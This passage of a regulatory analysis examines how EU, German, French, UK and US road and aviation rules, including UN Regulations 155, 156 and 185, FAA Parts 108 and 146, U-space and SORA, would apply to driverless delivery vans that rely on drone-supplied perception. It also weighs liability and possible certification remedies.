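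### National duties for remote staff

EU approval covers the vehicle, while member states keep the right to regulate how it operates in traffic. Germany used this right early, creating the *technical supervisor* in a 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act. This person can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the ADS off. The supervisor must respond to the vehicle's requests and contact the passengers without delay after an emergency stop.

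The German act also requires a stable and secure radio link, above all to the supervisor. If the link breaks, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition by itself, which the act describes as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The act is clearer than the UN text about where to stop. But it does not allow the vehicle to reduce its functions in stages, because a vehicle that is working properly must still stop when it loses contact with a supervisor it may not need.

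According to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, a decree separates the operator, who carries out remote interventions, from a supervisor, who verifies that staff follow the procedures. After a mistake like the one in Austin, this division could help investigators determine whether one person made an error or the procedure was bad. It would probably not have prevented the Austin mistake, because the supervisor does not have to confirm each answer.

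Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for companies to be licensed as operators and to take responsibility for trips with nobody in charge on board.

### The United States

*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that the federal standards to which US manufacturers certify their vehicles do not explicitly address driverless systems. The states control permission to test and deploy these systems, as well as insurance and enforcement. NHTSA has been reviewing the older rules, and its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 federal standards apply to new designs, particularly those with automated driving systems. That work makes it easier to certify a van without a steering wheel, but it does not create a test of whether the van can cope when its server is unavailable.

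The new global regulation will not fill this gap automatically. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 treaty should start its national process for adopting the text, but can notify the UN if it finds that it cannot adopt it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into its own rules. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case needs expert judgement.

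Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026, the same month Markey sent his questions to the seven companies and before his report came out. Sidley describes the bill as an attempt to expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the patchwork of state rules with a federal framework. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

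States can set their own requirements in the meantime, as California has. Its 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a communication link between the car and a remote operator, who also had to be able to talk to the passengers. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### How far the cybersecurity rules reach

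Two older UN regulations also apply to automated vehicles in countries that use them. Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and No. 156 requires it to control software updates. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars, vans, lorries and buses to comply with both.

Regulation No. 155 also covers some risks outside the vehicle. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include interactions with external systems, and the regulation's list of threats includes an attack that stops a server from providing services on which vehicles rely. The manufacturer must also show how it manages risks from suppliers and service providers. However, only the manufacturer needs a certificate. A drone firm or cloud company answers to the manufacturer through its contract, if it has one. If a delivery company buys vans from one firm and hires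 drones from another, those two firms may have no contract with each other.

Regulation No. 155 also relies on the manufacturer's good faith, because it makes the manufacturer responsible for securing maintenance links that the manufacturer itself can use to access the vehicle. Ruter examined one such link on its Yutong bus.

Under Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must assess before an update whether the new software affects anything that the authority approved and, if so, have the approval extended. An identification number lets inspectors check which approved version a vehicle has. The regulation does not cover software on a drone or a server, so a new detector on the drone can affect when the van pulls out without counting as an update to the van. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) cites a UN notification of proposed amendments to No. 156, dated 12 June 2026.

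### A new drone supplier, or a server in another country

Suppose the delivery company replaces its drone supplier, and a few months later the server that passes the drone's data to the vans moves to a data centre 1,500 km farther away. The vans' brakes, sensors and steering do not change. The table shows whether the approval would probably have to be revisited.

| Regime | New drone supplier | Server moves | Who answers to the authority |
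|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | If it changes the approved type; the safety case needs an update in any case | Same | Manufacturer |
| EU 2022/1426 | If the van's software or the declared external functions change | If the declared external functions change | Manufacturer |
| Germany, national rules | Manufacturer has to show that connected systems are still secure | Same, including the radio link | Manufacturer, vehicle owner and technical supervisor, each for their own duties |
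| US federal rules | No prior approval exists | No prior approval exists | Manufacturer, after a defect or crash |
| US states | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | Usually the permit holder |

In the EU, whether a new drone changes the number that identifies the van's approved software version depends on the form of the data the drone sends. If it sends features, engineers will probably have to retrain the van's network for the new drone, which changes the software and therefore the number. If it sends finished detections in a standard format, the van's software can stay unchanged, and the number would then stay the same even if the new drone missed twice as many cyclists.

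The manufacturer's description of the drone also matters, because the manufacturer must submit any change to the approved documents to the authority. Replacing a drone named in the application is such a change, but a description such as "a drone with a position error under 0.5 m and a delay under 100 ms" covers any drone that meets those limits. Manufacturers have reason to prefer the broader description, and it is acceptable if someone verifies that each new supplier's drones meet the limits. Without that check, the authority has in effect approved drones that nobody has tested.

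Moving the server 1,500 km farther away adds about 15 ms of delay, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second and data going from the drone to the server and back to the van covers the extra distance twice. On a connection like the one in Sivas, where 95% of frames arrived within 105 ms, the same share would now take up to 120 ms. A van that needs pictures less than 100 ms old would lose its permission to pass more often. Under a broad description, the move would need reassessment only if someone measured the delay and found it over the limit.

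A regulator's power over a manufacturer does not determine who compensates the victim of an accident. Suppose the new drone fails to detect a cyclist and the van pulls out in front of her. In Germany, the vehicle's owner is liable even without fault and must also carry insurance that covers the technical supervisor. The cyclist can therefore claim without first finding out which machine failed.

She may also be able to claim against the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions. The Directive's example is traffic data supplied to a navigation system. On that reasoning, the drone's reports count as a component of the van, and both the van's manufacturer and the drone firm could be liable for a defect in them. But the service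 has to be under the manufacturer's control, which includes having authorised the connection. If the delivery company linked the new drones to its vans without asking the manufacturer, the manufacturer has a good defence, and her claim would more likely be against the delivery company and the drone firm.

In the United States, state courts would mostly decide the question. They would need to know what the drone reported, when the van received it and what the van did with it. The van's recorder may hold only the last two, and the drone firm's records may be on a server in another country.

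## Drone rules, certified data services and the combined system

The delivery company also needs permission from an aviation authority to fly the drone. Unlike road authorities, which start with a vehicle's design, aviation authorities start by assessing the planned flight, because the same small drone is a minor risk over an empty field and a serious one over a crowded market. They want to know where the drone will fly, who is responsible for it and what it will do if it loses contact.

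Drone rules also cover some of the services that a flight depends on. A pilot on board can look out for other traffic, but a drone beyond its operator's sight relies on position data, a radio link and often a computer service that keeps it away from other aircraft. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a US think tank, predicts that aviation safety at low altitude will depend on this network of software, people and services as well as on reliable aircraft. A drone that guides a driverless van falls under these rules because nobody is in the van to watch the drone.

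### The proposed US rules for flights beyond the operator's sight

Most commercial operators in the United States still need an individual waiver to fly a drone out of sight. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed permanent rules in two parts. Part 108 would govern the flights, and Part 146 the companies that supply data to the operators.

The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July. Harrison (2026) noted at the time, in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, that its content was not public. The provisions described here are therefore from the 2025 proposal, and some may have changed.

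According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), Part 108 would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including their load and fly no higher than 400 feet (122 m). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") explains that manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry standards instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. Operators would need FAA approval for the area where they fly, adequate communications coverage there, and a procedure for lost contact. Small, lower-risk operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need an operating certificate, which involves a closer review and a safety management system.

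A drone that guides a van does not fit this scheme neatly. The FAA lists the purposes the rule would allow, such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveying. Guiding road vehicles is not among them, so the company would probably have to present its flights as surveying. Flights would also have to start from pre-designated locations with controlled access, which seems to rule out launching a drone from the van's roof wherever a lorry blocks the street. The drone would have to come from a depot, and in the earlier battery example, a three-minute flight each way helped to limit one drone's cover to 63% of the time.

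The most disputed provision would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Drones would have to yield to any that do, to aircraft taking off or landing, and to all crewed aircraft near busy airports or above the most densely populated areas, as the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed this provision, and the FAA reopened the consultation for two weeks in January 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid collisions.

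For the van, the duty to yield matters more than the priority. If a rescue helicopter broadcasting its position approaches while the van is in the oncoming lane, the drone has to get out of the way. The rule is right, but the van then needs a way to finish its manoeuvre without the drone.

### Who needs a certificate under Part 146

Part 146 would apply to automated data service providers, companies that supply traffic data and related services to drone operators. DRONELIFE describes two of these services. *Strategic deconfliction* checks that a planned flight does not conflict with other operators' plans. *Conformance monitoring* raises an alert when a drone behaves abnormally, for example by leaving its planned route.

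The provider would need a certificate for the company and a separate authorisation for each service, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025). It would also have to run a safety management system, protect its data against attack, keep its test records and give notice of software updates. A drone operator could provide the services itself or buy them from another company.

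Either way, Crowell & Moring explains, operators would have to use such services to keep their drones safely apart from other drones and crewed aircraft. These traffic services are already in commercial use. In Butterworth-Hayes's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Reinaldo Negron of the drone delivery company Wing says that operators in five states use them every day. The FAA evaluates such services even without Part 146. Its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires a test report from an accepted source for both deconfliction and conformance monitoring, but the agency does not expect detailed test results.

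The standards body ASTM has published a specification that divides these services into roles that an authority can authorise one by one. Negron says that the FAA's proposal recognises the safety case in this specification, and that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory validated it independently. Aviation therefore has performance requirements, a test method and an independent check for one narrow service, but nothing comparable exists for a drone's report that a lane is empty.

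Strategic deconfliction works better for a delivery drone, whose route and timing can be planned in advance, than for a drone that follows a van through traffic. Suppose the van needs the drone above a street for an eight-second pass but may arrive up to three minutes early or late. The company has to reserve the airspace for 368 seconds, 46 times as long as the pass. Similarly, Abigail Smith reports in *FAA Part 146* that participants at an industry meeting feared alerts about tiny deviations would lead operators to reserve more airspace than they need. With many vans in one district, such reservations could block each other.

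The scope of Part 146 is also disputed. The US Chamber of Commerce wants it to apply only to the certified provider and not, for example, to a wireless company that supplies the provider's connection. The drone company DroneUp wants certification to be required for mobile networks only if they deliver complete safety services. It also wants oversight to increase with risk, from a "light touch" for advisory tools such as local weather reports to full assurance for services that keep aircraft apart.

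Grading oversight by risk is sensible, but the word "advisory" could mislead. The remote agent in Austin only gave advice, but the Waymo car drove past a school bus because of it. A drone's list of cars is also formally advice, even when the van has no other information about whether the oncoming lane is empty.

### What follows if a service fails

Under the proposal, the operator would report to the FAA any data service failure, loss of control or communication, unplanned landing, or property damage above $500, as well as certain security breaches. According to DRONELIFE, the rule would also provide for alerting other airspace users to abnormal flights.

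The van is not an airspace user, so the company would have to arrange for it to receive such alerts. The alerts would need to arrive quickly, because at 5 m/s the van travels 50 m in ten seconds, which is more than the length of the pass.

Investigators could also receive separate reports about the same event without realizing they are connected. The FAA might learn that a traffic service failed at 2:03 pm, while a road authority learns that a van stopped in the oncoming lane at the same minute. Unless somebody compares the reports, the service failure looks like a minor technical fault and the van's stop looks like a driving error. If the van hit a parked car because of wrong information from the drone, it is unclear whether the drone operator would have to report the damage, since the drone itself hit nothing.

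A company that acts as its own provider may run dispatch, drone control and the traffic service on the same servers. The FAA could certify the traffic service without learning that a server failure would also cut off the vans. This is the common-cause failure described earlier, but here two regulators each oversee only part of the system.

### Certified traffic services in Europe

In the EU, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664 (2021) created certified services for *U-space*, airspace that a member state designates for drone traffic. Four services are mandatory there: sharing each drone's identity and position, supplying information about airspace limits, authorising flights, and warning operators about other aircraft nearby. A state can also require weather information and conformance monitoring.

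Each provider needs a certificate from a national authority or from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and must use systems that guarantee the service's quality and latency. As in the US proposal, a drone operator can provide the services itself, but it then needs the certificate too.

Because these duties depend on where the drone flies, a van could start its round under U-space and finish it in a suburb where no certified traffic service is required. Air traffic controllers can also temporarily restrict part of U-space to let a crewed aircraft through. As with the US duty to yield, the drone may then have to leave a van in the middle of a manoeuvre.

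The regulation sets strict latency requirements, but only for information that helps to manage drone traffic. The traffic information service covers aircraft, not cars. A provider could meet every requirement even if the drone's pictures of the street reached the van half a second late.

### Adequate for the flight, but perhaps not for the van

Outside the simplest cases, a European operator also needs authorisation from its national aviation authority, usually after a specific operations risk assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method. The operator estimates the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size, its speed and the population density, and the danger to crewed aircraft based on the type of airspace. Together, the two results determine how much evidence the operator must supply.

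One of SORA's safety objectives is that external services must be adequate for the operation. It covers any outside service that is necessary for the safety of the flight, which might include satellite positioning or a mobile network. The evidence required rises with the risk:

| Level of assurance | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|
| Low | A declaration that the service performs well enough |
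| Medium | Evidence such as a service agreement, and a way to monitor services that affect critical flight systems |
| High | The same, plus demonstrations of the performance and a check by a competent third party |

This comes closer to the van's needs than anything in the road rules, because it requires someone to consider whether an outside service is good enough for a particular use. But that use is the drone's flight, and a network that is adequate for the flight could still be inadequate for the car. With delays like those on the commercial 5G network in Sivas, the car on the country road would keep losing its permission to drive faster, but a drone that can hover by itself while it waits for a command might cope easily.

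SORA also examines what the drone receives rather than what it sends to the van, which is where the van's problem lies. If a drone hovers steadily in its assigned place but reports that a lane is empty when there is a cyclist in it, its operator has still kept control of the flight. The assessment considers people the drone might fall on and aircraft it might hit, but not a cyclist hit by a van some distance away.

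### Taking the van and its drone through approval

The table shows which authority would examine each part if a company wanted to use the van and its drone on narrow streets in both the EU and the United States. The US column applies only if the FAA adopts its proposal unchanged.

| Part | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Van and its ADS | National type-approval authority | Manufacturer certifies the van itself; states may require a permit; NHTSA can act later |
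| Drone as an aircraft | National aviation authority, with EASA examining designs for higher-risk flights | FAA, using the manufacturer's tests against industry standards |
| Flight | National aviation authority, usually with SORA | FAA, through a permit or certificate |
| Traffic service | National authority or EASA, in U-space | FAA, under Part 146 |
| Radio link | Telecoms regulator for the frequency; aviation authority for the effect on the flight | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for the frequency; FAA for the effect on the flight |
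| Drone's detections as an input to driving | Type-approval authority, through the manufacturer's description and safety case | Nobody at federal level in advance; a state might ask |

The drone's radio link could pass both FCC and FAA checks without anyone establishing that its pictures reach the van in time. Under FCC rules published in the Federal Register (2025), drone operators can obtain protected frequencies in part of the 5030–5091 MHz band. This protection reduces interference from other users, but a building can still block the signal. The FAA would require adequate communications coverage for the flight.

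The command link could be another problem. In *Part 108*, its suggested comments on the proposal, Drone U objects that the proposal would ban command links in the unlicensed 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands, which Wi-Fi uses. If that reading is correct, a van could not steer its drone over Wi-Fi, as the vehicle in Southwest Research Institute's patent does. It could perhaps still receive video over Wi-Fi, because the ban would apply to commands.

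The authorities may even examine the same camera for different purposes. Near busy airports and above the most densely populated areas, the FAA's proposal would require a drone to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The operator would have to show the FAA that the drone can detect a light aircraft, but not that it can detect a cyclist.

In Europe, the type-approval authority can ask that question, because the manufacturer has to describe the external functions that the van uses. But the authority asks the van's manufacturer, which may have only a data sheet from the drone firm. In the United States, the FAA's proposed Part 146 would not fill the gap. According to the US Department of Transportation's abstract of the proposal, the rules cover third-party services that support flights beyond the operator's sight, whereas the drone's list of cars supports the van's driving.

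Some dangers arise only when the approved parts work together. Suppose the traffic service finds that another drone is due to fly above the same street at 25 m, so it moves the van's drone up to 55 m. This makes the air traffic safer but can worsen the van's perception. In the *Griffin* simulations, a drone that sent finished detections helped the car slightly at 25 m but made its results worse at 55 m. Every authority could still find that its own part of the system meets the rules.

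The van's manufacturer could prevent this by making a height of 25 m a condition of using the drone's view. The van would then wait whenever the drone had to climb. This works only if the manufacturer knows that traffic services can change the drone's height, and if the drone reports the change to the van. Neither approval process is designed to bring together the people who know these things.

### Certifying the drone's view as a service

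One remedy is to treat the drone's detections as a certified data service. Aviation offers a precedent. In 2014, EASA proposed organisation requirements for companies that prepare aircraft navigation databases, partly so that the authority and every aircraft operator that bought their data would not both have to oversee them. The same reasoning applies to drones, because five van manufacturers that each had to audit ten drone services would carry out 50 audits, while an authority could issue ten certificates.

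The certificate would need to specify how often the service misses an oncoming car and in which conditions, how late its reports may arrive, and how it marks road it has not seen. Unlike a navigation database, a live report cannot be checked before use because it is out of date within seconds, so the authority would have to certify the process that produces the reports.

The main obstacle is the amount of evidence. If a service misses an oncoming car with probability p, and each encounter is independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is

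P = (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 300,000, P is about 5%. A test of that length with no misses would therefore give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. Suppose 100 vans each pass 100 parked vehicles a day and meet an oncoming car one time in five. They collect 2,000 encounters a day, so the test takes 150 days. If the drone firm releases a new detector every three months, the test never finishes unless the firm can show that much of the old evidence still applies.

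A probability of 1 in 100,000 is also not especially low. If each van depended on the drone for one such encounter a day, a fleet of 3,000 could miss an oncoming car about once a month. Not every miss would cause a crash, since the other driver may brake or the van's own sensors may detect the car in time. Even so, regulators are unlikely to be comfortable with that rate.

Certification could also reduce competition. Abigail Smith reports fears that operators would be locked into a few large traffic-service providers, and testing on this scale would be even harder for a small drone firm. The FAA and a road authority would probably have to assess the system jointly before it could be certified, because the FAA's relevant experience is with data services and the road authority's is with driving. A joint assessment would be slower at first.

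### Making the manufacturer answer for everything

Legislators could instead make the van's manufacturer responsible for every source that its ADS uses. The EU already does this for automated parking, and UN Regulation No. 185 takes a similar approach by requiring the manufacturer to present a safety case for the ADS. This would need no new type of certificate. It would also make the manufacturer responsible for finding problems such as the change of height, which it is best placed to do because it knows what the van does with each report.

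The manufacturer would pass the requirements on to the drone firm, for example through assumption-and-guarantee contracts. It could demand test results, advance notice of software changes and the right to disconnect a service that performs badly. A large manufacturer can probably get these terms from a small drone firm, but is unlikely to get them from a national mobile network. It cannot negotiate with an air traffic controller who closes the airspace.

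A manufacturer can be answerable for a service it doesn't control, so one that carries the whole risk may accept only its own drones. That would make testing much easier, and it may work best in a port or a factory where one company runs everything. In a city, however, it would tie the delivery company to one supplier, and a street with vans from five manufacturers might need five sets of drones.

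The remedy also depends on the manufacturer knowing about the drone. If the delivery company connects one without permission, the manufacturer cannot have tested it. The van's software would have to reject unknown drones, and a manufacturer could use that restriction to shut out competitors.

### Approving only vans that are safe without the drone

The simplest remedy is to approve a van only if it is safe without a drone. The road authority can then test the van without assessing the drone, and the aviation authority can treat the drone as an ordinary aircraft with a camera.

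However, a van that can handle losing the video may still act on a false report. Approval would therefore have to require the precaution described earlier, that a drone's report may make the van wait but must never be its only reason to go.

This rule prevents the pass on the narrow street, which was the main reason for having the drone. The loss may be modest. If a van gets stuck behind a lorry on a narrow street five times a day and waits four minutes each time, it loses 20 minutes of a ten-hour shift, or about 3%. A single drone that is present 63% of the time could save at most 12.6 of those minutes, and less if it has to give way to other aircraft or stay on the ground in strong wind. That saving would have to cover the cost of the drone, its depot, permits and traffic service.

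For ordinary streets, requiring the van to be safe on its own is the easiest remedy to defend at present. The real-world recordings of cars and drones do not come close to demonstrating a miss rate as low as 1 in 100,000, and they do not test the far end of the road, which the van needs to see. The company would lose a few minutes a day under this requirement, but a mistaken approval could put a van in front of an oncoming car.

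It also leaves a way to gather the missing evidence. On wide streets, the van can check the drone's reports against its own sensors each time it edges out. The drone firm could record hundreds of thousands of encounters this way without anyone relying on its reports. Regulators could require companies to share the results, including the misses, and use them to decide whether to consider a certificate for narrow streets. The company would still have to show that results from wide streets apply to narrow ones, where trees and buildings block more of the drone's view.
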